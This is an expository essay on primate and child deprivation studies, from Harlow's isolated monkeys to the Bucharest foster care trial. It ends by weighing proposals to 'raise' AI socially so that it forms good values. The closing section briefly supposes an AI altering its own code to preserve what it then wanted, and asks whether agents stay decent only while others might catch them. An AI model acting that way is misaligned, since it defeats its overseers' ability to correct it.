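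The harm from isolation therefore differs between species in kind as well as severity. Rocking and self-clasping can't be the main reason that isolates fail socially, because pigtails failed without much of either. An abnormal habit also doesn't prove that an animal is socially damaged, as the crab-eating macaques show. Nursery-reared pigtails tend to lose their abnormal habits as they grow up, according to Neal and colleagues, while rhesus monkeys keep theirs.

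Differences in social life may explain some of the variation between species. In the 1960s, Charles Kaufman and Leonard Rosenblum removed mothers from groups of pigtail and bonnet macaques. The pigtail infants became hunched and withdrawn. The bonnet infants were much less affected, because other females in the group held and looked after them. Predicting how the loss of its mother will affect an infant therefore requires knowing who else normally cares for the young.

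A researcher who had studied only rhesus monkeys would have wrongly predicted the habits of isolated pigtail macaques and the social behavior of isolated crab-eating macaques, even though all three species belong to the same genus. Rhesus monkeys and humans last shared an ancestor about 25 million years ago, as Tung and Gilad note. Rhesus results can show that a kind of harm is possible in a social primate and suggest what to look for in children, but they can't show how severe the harm would be in a child or which abilities it would affect.

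Rhesus monkeys became the standard subject largely for convenience. In Suomi's account, Harlow worked with many species in the 1930s, but only rhesus and capuchin monkeys reliably survived in the laboratory. Capuchins were clever but wouldn't sit through hundreds of learning trials, and Harlow said he had to choose between "a factory worker and an artist." He chose the rhesus, which was the most badly affected of the three macaque species that Sackett's group compared. If he had used crab-eating macaques, isolation might be known today mainly for producing strange habits.

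## Orphaned apes, wild monkeys and children from institutions

Outside the laboratory, hunters have orphaned chimpanzees, families have kept apes as pets, wild monkeys often lose their mothers, and Romania once raised many thousands of children in bleak institutions. These cases can show whether the laboratory findings hold in less artificial conditions, and some involve humans or species much closer to humans than macaques are. Their weakness is that deprived individuals usually differ from others in more than their upbringing. The main exception is a trial in Bucharest that randomly assigned children to foster care.

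### Chimpanzees that lost their mothers to hunters

Traders who wanted infant chimpanzees usually killed the mothers to get them. In *Early maternal loss affects social integration of chimpanzees throughout their lifetime* (2015), Kalcher-Sommersguter, Preuschoff and colleagues compared adults that had been taken as infants with zoo-born chimpanzees that had grown up with their mothers. Observers recorded how often each animal groomed another or was within arm's reach of one.

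| Group | Animals | Early life | Later life | Grooming of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, early loss | 10 | Captured at about 1 to 2 years | Alone for 23 years on average, then in groups | Only two groomed at all |
| Laboratory, later loss | 8 | Captured at about 3 to 4 years, then a year with age-mates | Alone for about 16 years, then in groups | Intermediate |
| Zoo orphans | 7 | Captured at about 1 to 2 years, then mostly with age-mates | In stable zoo groups for decades | Clearly reduced |
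| Undeprived | 16 | Born in a zoo and raised by their mothers | In the same zoo groups | Highest |

The laboratory chimpanzees had only just moved into groups when the observations began, and they let few others sit close to them. By their second year together, they no longer differed significantly from the zoo chimpanzees in this respect, though some still avoided company.

Grooming recovered much less. Eight of the ten chimpanzees that had reached the laboratory as infants still did not groom any companions in their second year of group life. The zoo orphans also groomed less than the undeprived chimpanzees, although some had lived in a stable group for more than 40 years. Old age is an unlikely explanation, because records from one of the zoos show that its orphans also groomed little about 30 years earlier, when they were in their prime.

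Infant chimpanzees groom their mothers more and more during their first few years, and Kalcher-Sommersguter and colleagues suggest that the early orphans lacked this practice. The chimpanzees captured later had spent three or four years with their mothers, and even after some 16 years alone they groomed more than the early orphans. This supports the idea, but the later-captured chimpanzees had also spent about seven fewer years alone, which could explain part of the difference.

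The comparison cannot separate the effects of losing a mother from those of everything else that happens during capture. All the orphans were born in the wild, while all the undeprived chimpanzees were born in zoos. The orphans had probably seen their mothers killed, and had then survived a long journey and a complete change of surroundings. The zoo-born animals may also have had more relatives in their groups to groom.

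### Apes raised as pets and performers

Chimpanzees born in captivity and raised by people have lacked the company of other chimpanzees but have not been through capture. Freeman and Ross (2014), in *The impact of atypical early histories on pet or performer chimpanzees*, observed 60 captive-born chimpanzees in zoos and sanctuaries, 36 of them former pets or performers. They used each animal's records to estimate how much of its first four years it had spent with chimpanzees, with people or with both. The table shows the average percentage of observed time the animals later spent on each activity.

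| Activity | Infancy mainly with people (6 animals) | Mixed (32) | Infancy mainly with chimpanzees (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming others | 2.4 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| Being groomed | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| Sexual behavior with others | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Social play | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Eating feces | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.6 |

The differences in grooming were large. The difference in play was not statistically significant, but the study included only six animals raised mainly by people and could easily have missed a real difference. Aggression didn't differ either, though the observers saw almost none in any group. Freeman and Ross cite a study of African sanctuaries in which orphans played more than mother-reared chimpanzees, but in shorter bouts that more often turned into fights. Perhaps some orphans want to play but lack the ability to keep a game friendly.

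Eating feces was most common in the chimpanzees with the most normal early company, although zookeepers usually regard it as abnormal. Freeman and Ross think chimpanzees learn it from each other. If so, companions make normal behavior possible and also pass on particular habits, including some that people would not want an ape to have.

Chimpanzees with similar backgrounds tended to live at the same institutions, which makes the grooming figures harder to interpret. A former pet that lives with other former pets may groom little partly because its companions don't groom back.

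Crailsheim, Stüger and colleagues (2020), in *Early life experience and alterations of group composition*, avoided some of this problem by studying 18 chimpanzees, former pets and performers, at a single rescue center in Spain over 12 years. Nine came from the wild and nine were born in captivity. Those that had spent more than half of their first five years without other chimpanzees groomed less than the rest. But the wild-caught animals, even those that had lived with other chimpanzees as infants, groomed less than captive-born ones raised mostly without their own kind.

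This result suggests that capture, or something that goes with it, did more harm than growing up without other chimpanzees. It also weakens the case that the zoo orphans groomed little only because they had no mother to practice on. The wild-caught animals in Spain reached the center at about 24 years old on average, compared with 9 for the captive-born ones. Age at arrival had no detectable effect of its own, but most of the wild-caught animals arrived as adults and most of the captive-born ones didn't, so 18 animals are too few to separate the effects of age and origin well.

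Chimpanzees that grow up among people still seem able to live in a group, tolerating companions and responding to changes among them. In Spain, both wild-caught and captive-born chimpanzees concentrated their grooming on fewer partners when staff added or removed animals, and spread it more evenly when the group was stable. A human upbringing most clearly reduces grooming, which people seldom do with chimpanzees, and perhaps sexual behavior. The chimpanzees studied are probably not the worst cases, because one that can't live with others never enters a study of group life. The Spanish researchers, for example, left out one male because they had never observed him in a group of more than two.

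Grooming is one of the few things a chimpanzee regularly does for another's benefit, but it is an imperfect measure of caring because chimpanzees also trade it for food, tolerance and support in fights. An animal that grooms little may be indifferent to its companions, or it may be nervous, unpracticed or bad at making alliances.

### Hardship and survival in wild baboons

Some wild primates lose their mothers in infancy without human involvement, and researchers can follow the survivors for life. *Cumulative early life adversity predicts longevity in wild baboons* (Tung, Archie and colleagues, 2016) covers 196 females in Amboseli, Kenya, whom observers had known since birth. It counts six kinds of early hardship: a drought in the first year, birth into a large group, a low-ranking mother, a socially isolated mother, the mother's death before the daughter was four, and a sibling born within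 18 months.

Females with no early hardship had a predicted median lifespan of 24 years, compared with 18.6 years for those with one hardship and 8.9 years for those with three or more. The mother's death was the most harmful single event, and tripled a daughter's risk of dying at any given adult age. Females with more early hardship also had weaker ties to other adult females, but not to adult males.

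The link between hardship and isolation remained when Tung and colleagues left the mother's death out of the count of hardships, so missing a mother's company can't be the whole cause. Droughts and crowded groups mean less food, and a female that was underfed when young might have less energy for grooming as an adult, whatever her social experience. Rank is another possible cause, because baboon daughters usually inherit their mothers' rank. The analysis of social ties adjusted for a female's own rank as an adult, but not for all the effects of low rank while she was growing up.

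The harm can extend to the next generation. Zipple, Archie and colleagues (2019), in *Intergenerational effects of early adversity on survival in wild baboons*, found that young baboons were more likely to die before the age of four if their mothers had suffered early hardship, regardless of the young animals' own experience. Some infants of Harlow's motherless mothers also died, but probably for a different reason. Many of the baboons that died young did so shortly before their mothers, which suggests that the mothers were in poor health rather than indifferent or abusive.

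The lifespan study included only females that reached age four. According to *Social influences on survival and reproduction*, only about half of the females in Amboseli live long enough to reproduce. If the worst-affected infants die first, a study of the surviving adults underestimates the harm of early hardship. This is less of a problem in laboratories, where staff feed and protect animals that would die in the wild.

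### Gorillas that turned to the rest of the group

Losing a mother seems to do much less harm to mountain gorillas. Morrison, Eckardt and colleagues (2021) used 53 years of records from Rwanda in *Social groups buffer maternal loss in mountain gorillas*. Of 200 young gorillas, 59 lost their mothers between the ages of two and eight, when the mother died or moved to another group. Their survival didn't differ significantly from that of the others, and orphaned females had their first infants at about the usual age.

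The evidence on survival is much stronger for males than for females. For females orphaned between two and four, the estimated risk of death was about twice that of females that kept their mothers. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published estimate and its standard error, runs from

e^(0.73 − 1.96 × 0.592) ≈ 0.65 to e^(0.73 + 1.96 × 0.592) ≈ 6.6

times the normal risk. This includes the threefold increase in baboons. For males orphaned at the same age, the interval ends at about 2.1, so an effect as large as the one in baboons is unlikely.

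Behavioral records show how the group may have helped. Before losing their mothers, the young gorillas had spent 39 percent of their time within two meters of them. In the six months afterward, they spent enough extra time near other gorillas that they had company slightly more often than before. The dominant male's contact with them increased most, whether or not he was their father. But friendly physical contact, such as grooming and resting against each other, fell by 31 percent overall.

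Morrison, Eckardt and colleagues (2026), in *Social adversity in early life has minimal, predominantly positive long-term consequences*, studied the behavior of 164 gorillas after the age of six. Early social hardship, including the loss of either parent and the killing of another infant in the group, had little effect on how often the gorillas fought, mated or made friendly contact. Orphans were more than twice as likely to leave their birth group. Among females that stayed, those that had lost their mothers seemed to have weaker relationships with males, although the 95 percent interval for the effect included zero.

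Some gorillas with difficult early lives had stronger relationships than others. Selective survival could explain part of this. Young gorillas that lost the group's dominant male were about five times as likely to die early, but those that survived were unusually likely to go on living, presumably because they were the strongest. Their strength may also have made them attractive companions.

All the orphans in the 2021 study were at least two years old when they lost their mothers, because younger gorillas depend on their mothers for milk. They had therefore had at least two years of constant care, which Harlow's isolates never had. The study shows that a good group can make up for much of the loss of a mother after that age, but not what happens to an ape that has had no care at all.

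Baboons and gorillas also live in different kinds of groups. A baboon mother gives her daughter a rank and allies. Among gorillas, rank matters less to females, and the dominant male protects every infant. As with the macaque species that Kaufman and Rosenblum compared, losing a mother does more harm when others in the group don't provide what she did.

### Attachment in wild chimpanzees

Psychologists call a child's attachment disorganized if the child has no consistent way of getting comfort and may fear the person who provides it. This pattern is common among children in institutions and among chimpanzees raised by people in nurseries. In *Evidence of organized but not disorganized attachment in wild Western chimpanzee offspring*, Rolland, Nodé-Langlois and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 50 young chimpanzees living with their mothers in Ivory Coast.

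In 3,795 hours of observation, no infant chimpanzee attacked its mother, rocked or pulled out its own hair. When something frightened the young chimpanzees and they whimpered or screamed, they were more likely to end up close to their mothers. Some went to their mothers more than others their age, which Rolland and colleagues compare to secure attachment in children. Others tended to cope alone, which resembles the avoidant pattern.

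The researchers found no cases among 50 animals, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. They also couldn't stage the separations and reunions that psychologists use with children, so they may have missed subtle signs. Any disorganized infants in the wild may die before anyone observes them. Still, the result makes it likely that the disturbed attachments of captive apes come from how people raised them rather than from normal variation in the species.

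### Rutter's objection to "maternal deprivation"

Michael Rutter, a British child psychiatrist, argued in his 1972 book *Maternal Deprivation Reassessed* that the term "maternal deprivation" covered several different experiences with different results. A young child who goes into a hospital is upset because the separation disrupts an existing bond. Low intelligence among children in institutions comes mainly from having too little to do and too few people to talk to. Delinquency has more to do with family conflict than with separation. An inability to care about others, which Bowlby had called an affectionless character, may come from never having formed a bond. Rutter also thought that the bond didn't have to be with the mother.

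His distinction between losing a bond and never having one applies to many of the primates in these studies. Harlow's isolates never had a bond, while the orphaned gorillas had one and lost it. The baboons that went through a drought may have had good relationships with their mothers but too little to eat. Calling all of this maternal deprivation suggests that problems which may be unrelated have the same cause and the same cure.

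Children in an institution usually have other children around them but few adults who stay and respond to them. In this respect, an institution resembles peer-rearing more than total isolation, although Harlow used isolated monkeys to estimate what orphanages do to children. Life in an institution may also involve poor food, little to play with and illness. Rutter's argument implies that researchers should change one of these conditions at a time and measure several outcomes separately.

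### The Bucharest trial of foster care

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, it began in April 2001 with 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six institutions, after the researchers had excluded children with genetic syndromes or fetal alcohol syndrome. The researchers drew names from a hat to assign 68 children to foster families they had found and trained, and 68 to stay in the institutions. Another 72 children who had always lived with their own families served as a comparison.

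The researchers left half of the children in institutions they believed were harmful. They defended this by arguing that Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the trial took nothing away from these children. They also promised not to interfere if the authorities later found a child a home, and many of the children assigned to stay did leave. By about age 12, children in the trial had spent between 4 and 100 percent of their lives in an institution, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*.

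Because of these moves, the trial probably underestimates the benefit of leaving an institution. The researchers compared the children by their original assignment, which keeps the comparison fair, but some of the children counted as institutional had spent years in families.

Nelson and colleagues reported in 2007 that the children who went to foster care scored higher on tests of mental development than those assigned to stay, especially if they moved early. At three and a half, children placed before 18 months averaged 94 and those placed after 30 months about 80, compared with 77 for the children assigned to stay and 103 for those who had never lived in an institution. In a separate study, Smyke and colleagues found that about half of the foster children had a secure attachment to their caregiver at this age, compared with 18 percent of the children assigned to stay and 65 percent of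 those raised at home. Children who moved before the age of two were more likely to have a secure attachment.

The study randomly assigned children to foster care but did not randomize their age at placement. Children placed later had spent less time with their foster families before the tests, so some of the apparent sensitive period could reflect shorter treatment. Later tests can help distinguish the two, because a gap due only to shorter treatment should shrink over time.

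At least some benefits of foster care lasted into adolescence. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that at age 16 the foster care group was less irritable than the group assigned to stay in institutions.

### Callousness in twelve-year-olds

IQ and irritability are poor measures of what a child cares about. The trial's best evidence on that is *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015). Callous-unemotional traits are a lack of guilt and empathy and a limited concern for other people. High levels in childhood increase the risk of aggression and can precede psychopathy, though many children with these traits don't become psychopaths.

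Psychologists usually measure the traits with a questionnaire of 24 statements about the child, each rated from 0 to 3. Some statements concern indifference to other people's feelings, some a lack of effort or care about doing things well, and some only how openly the child shows emotion. A high score is therefore not a pure measure of bad values, because a kind but reserved child will get some points for being reserved.

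Humphreys and colleagues had scores for 95 of the 136 children in the trial and for 50 children who had never lived in an institution. The children's average age was 12 years and 9 months. Those who had lived in institutions scored higher than those who had not. Among boys, those assigned to foster care scored significantly lower than those assigned to stay in an institution.

*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with boys and girls combined, the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly, but children assigned to stay were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off for very high traits. The cut-off appears to have been two standard deviations above the average. Only about 2 percent of people score that high on a bell curve, so the ratio probably depends on a handful of children and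 could easily have been much smaller or larger.

It is also uncertain that foster care helps boys and not girls. If the 95 children were evenly divided by sex and assignment, there were about 24 boys and 24 girls in each group. A comparison of two groups of 24 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least

2.8 × √(2/24) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations,

which would be a large effect for any program. A real but moderate benefit for girls would probably have gone undetected. The same problem makes the result for boys likely to be an overestimate, since a small study usually reaches significance only when chance has helped.

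Two other features of the study could have biased the comparison. About 30 percent of the children in the trial had no score, and those who dropped out may have differed between the groups. The scores also came from caregivers who knew the children's histories. A foster mother who has raised a boy since he was two may see kindness in him that a staff member responsible for many children would miss.

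Even so, this is the most relevant experiment on whether care affects concern for others, because its subjects were human children assigned at random and the outcome was close to what people mean by values. The evidence supports a benefit for boys, though its size is quite uncertain.

### Responding to distress

To find out which part of good care mattered, the researchers also filmed the children with their caregivers at 30 and 42 months, NEJM Journal Watch reports, and rated how warm the adults were and how well they responded when a child was upset. In boys, caregivers' responses to distress statistically accounted for the effect of foster care on callousness, but their warmth didn't.

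If this is right, affection alone is not enough. A caregiver can be cheerful and loving much of the time and still fail to come when a child cries. The finding also fits the monkey experiments, in which a cloth mother was always soft and available but never responded to the infant.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for foster care itself, because nobody randomly assigned caregivers to be responsive. A boy who was already more attached to people may have been easier to comfort at three and less callous at twelve. Warmth and responsiveness also tend to go together, and with so few boys, if one was measured slightly better than the other, it could look like the only one that matters.

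A caregiver's response to distress could make a child less callous in at least two ways. A child who is regularly comforted may learn to stay calm enough to notice when other people are upset, in which case the care enables a concern that was ready to develop. Or the child may learn from the caregiver's example that people should help someone who is crying, in which case the care teaches the concern. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because the responsive caregivers provided both comfort and an example.

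The children with high scores may still have had some concern for others. Pasalich and colleagues describe two routes to callousness. Some people have weak emotional reactions from the start, largely for genetic reasons. Others react strongly but have learned to shut off their feelings after abuse or neglect. A child of the second kind resembles an isolated monkey whose fear hides its interest in company, and should have a better chance of recovering with safe and reliable care. The questionnaire alone doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

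Directly teaching compassion to older children has been less successful so far. In a randomized trial by Pasalich and colleagues, adolescents in foster care took a six-week course meant to develop empathy. Their ratings of their own callousness did not change relative to those of adolescents still waiting to take it. But six weeks is very short, and the parents' ratings were lost through an error, so the trial is weak evidence that adolescence is too late for such teaching.

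### The Romanian adoptees

After the fall of Romania's communist government in 1989, many British families adopted children from its institutions. The English and Romanian Adoptees study, which Rutter led, followed 165 children who came from Romania before the age of three and a half, 21 of whom came from families rather than institutions. It compared them with 52 children who were born in Britain and adopted there before they were six months old.

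Most of the institutionalized children had entered in their first weeks of life, and few could leave before the government fell. How long they stayed therefore depended largely on when they were born rather than on how healthy or appealing they were. This makes the study more informative than most comparisons without random assignment, though adoptive parents still had some choice. It can't separate the effects of the length of deprivation from those of the age at which it ended, since the two were nearly the same for these children.

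Kreppner and colleagues reported in 2007 that children who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees. Those who had stayed longer had many more problems, but within this group problems did not clearly increase with length of stay. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues found a similar divide when the adoptees were in their early twenties. Those with more than six months of deprivation still had higher rates of poor attention, overfamiliarity with strangers and autism-like difficulties. Their early cognitive delays had mostly disappeared, and about a fifth had been free of serious problems at every assessment.

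These outcomes support Rutter's view that deprivation does several separate kinds of harm. If it caused a single general injury, performance on tests of thinking should not recover while problems relating to strangers persist.

Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous−unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, looked at callousness in the same group at about age 15. They counted the top fifth of scores as high. Time in an institution did not differ significantly between adolescents with high and low scores, though the difference came fairly close to significance (P = 0.08). Parents rated the adoptees as more callous than the adoptees rated themselves. By Pasalich and colleagues' cut-offs, the average score of those from institutions was high in the parents' ratings but not in the adolescents' own.

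Callousness in this group seldom came with serious misbehavior. Of 22 adolescents whose parents rated them as highly callous, 19 did not have conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression, theft or rule-breaking. Kumsta and colleagues suggest that good adoptive homes may have kept callous attitudes from leading to bad conduct, or that callousness caused by deprivation differs from the usual kind.

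Three of the seven adolescents with conduct disorder (43 percent) had high callousness scores, compared with 17 percent of those without it. With only seven cases, even this large difference was not statistically significant, so the result does not show that callousness and conduct disorder are unrelated. It is safer to conclude that a person can score high on callousness and still behave acceptably, which makes conduct alone an imperfect guide to whether someone cares about others.

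### Timing in monkeys and children

Harlow used a fourfold conversion, in which six months of isolation for a monkey corresponds to two years in an orphanage for a child. The results from Bucharest fit this conversion, since six months did lasting damage to his monkeys and the children who left institutions before about age two did best. The results for the adoptees don't, because their risk rose after six months in an institution, which would be only six weeks for a monkey, and Harlow's monkeys mostly recovered from twelve weeks of isolation. Those results fit the other conversion his group used, in which three months for a monkey equals six months for a child.

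Either study can be made to support Harlow's findings by choosing between the two conversions, so neither match is strong evidence. The two groups of children also had different experiences. The adoptees came from institutions where many children were badly underfed, while the Bucharest trial began more than a decade later. The trial enrolled no children younger than six months, so it couldn't have found a threshold at that age.

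Neither study has established an age after which children can no longer learn to care about others. Among the adoptees, the six-month divide applies to attention, overfamiliarity and autism-like difficulties, but not clearly to callousness. In Bucharest, the boys who became less callous had spent most of their lives in an institution before moving to foster care at around 22 months on average.

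## From monkey rearing to claims about how values form

Some psychologists and AI researchers have concluded from this research that a child, or even a machine, becomes good only if others raise it well. In *Seeds of Morality Must be Planted Rightly*, the psychologist Darcia Narvaez argues that most moral behavior comes from habits of feeling and perception rather than reasoning, and that care in the first years of life forms those habits. Her standard for good care is the "evolved nest," which includes years of breastfeeding, constant touch, quick responses to distress, free play with children of different ages and several devoted adults. She cites Harlow's monkeys as an example of what happens to young primates without such care, and says they became "asocial, autistic and violent."

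Narvaez thinks poor care does its harm mainly through stress. In *The Neurobiology of Moral Sensitivity*, she describes a baby often left to cry. If the baby gets help only when it screams, it learns that anger works. If it gets no help, it goes quiet and learns not to expect anything from others. Either way, its stress response becomes easy to set off, and it may grow into an adult who sees threats everywhere and puts self-protection first, by dominating people or withdrawing from them. A well-nurtured child can stay calm enough near someone in distress to respond to them. Tarsha and Narvaez likewise hold, in *The evolved nest, oxytocin functioning, and prosocial development*, that concern for others develops from supportive early care.

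Narvaez cites Harlow's 1958 paper for the violent monkeys, but it mostly describes infants becoming attached to cloth mothers. This is a small mistake, since Harlow's group did later find antisocial and violent monkeys. The bigger problem is that she applies the result to ordinary American childhoods, with their hospital births, early weaning and daycare. The monkeys that did worst had spent six months or more without any company. Those isolated for three months mostly recovered, and females raised with milder deprivation became adequate mothers.

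Her more direct evidence is that adults who report more nurturing childhoods also show more empathy. But unhappy adults may remember their childhoods as worse than they were, and children of warm parents may inherit genes that make them more empathetic.

### A proposal to raise AI

The *Neuro- and Developmental- Inspired AI White Paper*, from the University of Rochester's AI Horizons Institute, extends the argument to alignment in generative AI, which means making a system's goals and behavior fit human values. The institute objects that developers align language models only after the models have learned almost everything else. It proposes building into the models an artificial version of the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain that helps people restrain themselves. People with damage there can become compulsive and lose sympathy for others.

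According to the institute, monkeys raised in isolation mutilate their own young and can't interact with others, so having the right brain structure isn't enough. It concludes that an AI must be "raised in a social environment." Existing language models would act as surrogate parents. During "wake" phases, a parent model would talk with the young model, show it pictures and play it sounds. During "sleep" phases, the young model would work these experiences into its long-term knowledge. Once it could communicate, it might also learn directly from people. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots*, from Sheffield Hallam University, discusses a similar idea for robots.

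The institute overstates some of the evidence, making isolation appear to cause more kinds of harm than it did. It says isolated primates have severe cognitive impairments, but Harlow's isolated monkeys were nearly normal at learning tasks. It also describes the Romanian adoptees as orphans raised in isolation, but they had lived in institutions full of other children.

### The argument in four steps

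Neither Narvaez nor the institute sets the argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Isolation from birth ruins a monkey's social behavior.
2. The ruin is a failure to form good values.
3. The cause of the failure is missing social input.
4. AI training lacks that input.

The conclusion is that AI systems won't form good values unless someone raises them socially. Narvaez's argument needs only the first three premises, with children in place of monkeys. The AI version also assumes that an AI system forms values much as a monkey does. Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that social input is necessary, while a plan to raise an AI also depends on that input being close to sufficient.

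The first premise is mostly right for rhesus monkeys isolated for at least six months from birth, but "ruins" is too strong because younger companions restored much of the isolates' social behavior. The premise is also less true of crab-eating macaques, whose social behavior was close to normal after similar isolation.

### Missing values, fear and missing skill

The second premise is the weakest of the first three. A monkey raised in isolation that huddles in a corner may be indifferent, frightened or unskilled, and watching it huddle does little to show which.

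A made-up example shows how little. Suppose an indifferent isolate would avoid rough playmates 95 percent of the time, and a frightened one that wanted company would avoid them 90 percent of the time. Seeing an isolate avoid them multiplies the odds that it is indifferent rather than frightened by

0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06,

which hardly changes anything. Now give the isolate a gentle companion. Suppose an indifferent isolate has a 20 percent chance of seeking contact within a few weeks, and a frightened one an 80 percent chance. If the isolate does seek contact, the odds of indifference change by a factor of

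0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

With these numbers, one such success would outweigh about 25 independent observations of avoidance. The real probabilities are unknown, but this is why the experiments with infant therapists provide better evidence about what the isolated monkeys wanted than the earlier playroom tests.

The evidence still doesn't rule out that isolation left some values missing. A gentle companion might have created a wish for company instead of revealing one. Some motherless mothers ignored their infants for months, which looks more like indifference than fear. Boys assigned to stay in Romanian institutions also scored higher on callousness than boys assigned to foster care. So missing values may explain some individuals, but nobody has shown that they explain isolates in general.

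Narvaez's own theory is partly about fear. In most of her cases, stress suppresses a concern for others that the person might otherwise show, but she thinks that in extreme cases the brain networks for social concern never develop. If fear is the problem, making an isolate feel safe should help quickly, whereas feeling safe shouldn't be enough if the networks are missing. The young isolates' quick progress fits the fear explanation better.

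If isolates behaved badly mainly because they were afraid, their behavior is weak evidence about an AI system that doesn't have a monkey's stress response. The institute's argument about AI depends on the isolates having lacked the values themselves.

### What companions supplied

The third premise is that the isolated monkeys were missing social input. The chambers also deprived them of other things, and some of those losses had their own effects. Lack of movement, for example, led to rocking, which a moving artificial mother prevented. For social development, though, isolates do seem to have lacked mostly company, or at least a living partner that responds. Arcaro's group raised monkeys without letting them see faces, but people played with them every day, and the monkeys later fitted in with other juveniles.

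The isolation experiments are poor evidence for the institute's claim that families teach primates the norms of their societies. The infant therapists were a few months old and had no adult norms to teach, and the male isolates developed rough play even though their only socially skilled partners were females. Contact with other monkeys seems mostly to have enabled behavior that the isolates were already disposed to develop.

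Other experiments would have given the institute better evidence. Monkeys learned from companions to fear snakes, and young rhesus monkeys made peace more often after living with stumptail macaques. Females raised by abusive foster mothers often became abusive themselves. If AI systems learn values in a similar way, the choice of their company is crucial.

That is a problem for the plan to use language models as parents. The institute describes existing models as biased, prone to making things up and only superficially aligned. If parents teach values, a young model could learn these faults from its parents. If parents only enable values, their faults matter less, but the young model must already have good dispositions for them to bring out, and the institute says much less about where those would come from. An artificial orbitofrontal cortex could restrain norm-breaking behavior without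 the model caring about anyone.

The institute recognizes that children aren't blank slates, noting that infants attend to faces, voices and emotions from early on and are highly motivated to learn the norms around them. This is a fair summary of the research on children, but it weakens the analogy, because upbringing shapes children who are already interested in people.

### A creature that can respond to care

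Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, made this objection in 2008. He compared people who plan to make an AI kind by raising it lovingly to a spaceship captain who removes a control lever from the bridge of an alien ship, takes it home and expects it to work there. The lever stands for a loving upbringing, which people notice because it varies from one child to another. They overlook the machinery inside the child that responds to that upbringing because nearly every child has it.

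One of his examples is that children who grow up hearing a crude mixture of languages turn it into a new language with a full grammar, so they do more than absorb what they hear.

Yudkowsky also argued that responding to conditions takes more machinery than doing the same thing regardless. Any animal with thick fur needs the means to grow it, but one that grows it only in cold weather must also sense the cold and connect that sense to its fur growth. By the same reasoning, an AI that becomes kind only if people treat it kindly would be harder to design than one that is kind anyway. If an AI's only goal were to make paperclips, being raised by loving parents wouldn't change that goal.

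The primate evidence supports his main point. Sackett's group put three species of macaque through similar isolation and got three different results. Losing a mother harmed baboons more than mountain gorillas. Chimpanzees raised for years in human homes still didn't grow up to be like people. Comparing isolated with normally reared rhesus monkeys hides the importance of the animal's nature, because both groups share the same kind of nature.

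Yudkowsky's argument assumed that programmers would have to deliberately write emotional responses into an AI, but language models have since learned many human ways of responding from text. A model can tell a kind remark from a cruel one and answer each much as a person would. But knowing how people respond to kindness is different from becoming kinder because of it. Whether kind treatment changes a model's values depends on how the model learns, which its developers still choose.

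Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, thinks good social goals come only from a combination of suitable innate drives and suitable life experience. He points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving human homes, sometimes with violent results.

Byrnes has tried to work out what the innate part might be. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two drives that an AI might need. One makes it rewarding to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. The other makes it rewarding to think that people one admires approve of oneself, which Byrnes believes eventually leads to pride in being honest and helpful. Both drives need a way to identify the people they apply to. Byrnes suggests that humans innately respond to cues for this, including faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch.

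Such cues can fail in two ways. An AI might not recognize people as worth caring about, or it might devote effort to the welfare of teddy bears. The monkeys may have shown both errors. Some mothers that had been raised without mothers treated their own newborns as objects or threats, and infants became devoted to cloth figures and towels.

### Watching people or living with them

Byrnes is doubtful that an AI with these drives would need a human family. He thinks people learn more from watching others than from interacting with them, so an AI might learn a lot from videos. There is also a practical reason. He estimates that a brain-like AI could run a thousand times faster than a person and get 20 years of experience in about a week. If its training also required 5,000 hours of live conversation with one person, the conversation alone would take

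5,000 / (24 × 7) ≈ 30 weeks.

A developer that insisted on this would fall far behind one that didn't. Byrnes notes that several copies could talk to different people at once and share what they learned, which would reduce the delay.

In Mineka and Cook's experiments, monkeys learned to fear toy snakes by watching 12 sessions of videotape. But William Mason's partial isolates saw and heard other monkeys for more than two years and still groomed and mated poorly. The monkeys watching the tapes most likely learned because they already had ordinary social experience and could recognize another monkey's fear. Grooming and mating also take physical practice. If this explanation is right, a young monkey needs some direct contact before it can learn much from watching. An AI might not have the same limitation, because monkeys need contact partly to overcome a fear of being touched.

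A good childhood may also not be enough to keep an AI good. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to keep learning as an adult and to settle into whatever suits its drives in the real world. Childhood could still matter if the AI did something irreversible early on, or changed its own code to preserve what it then wanted. He also discusses whether people stay decent partly because they remain in contact with others who might catch them misbehaving, but he doesn't settle the question. The monkey research provides little evidence on this, because researchers usually isolated monkeys in infancy and gave them company later. They seldom tested whether a well-raised adult would stop caring about others after years alone.

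In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, built by copying how the brain works. They would first give it basic social drives like those of humans and then raise it in a loving family. In a later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, Jilk again argues for an AGI "educated and reared much like a human child."

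Building the drives into the AI first answers much of Yudkowsky's objection, because the upbringing would then have something to act on. The hard part is knowing which drives to copy and how they work. Byrnes thinks it is too early to plan the upbringing in detail because researchers don't yet understand the drives well enough.

Jilk and colleagues also suggest that social drives may be essential to developing intelligence. Harlow's isolates don't clearly contradict this, even though they did well on learning tests, because they presumably inherited normal social drives and lacked only company. Their results suggest that a monkey can learn to solve laboratory problems without company, but don't show whether it could do so without the drives.

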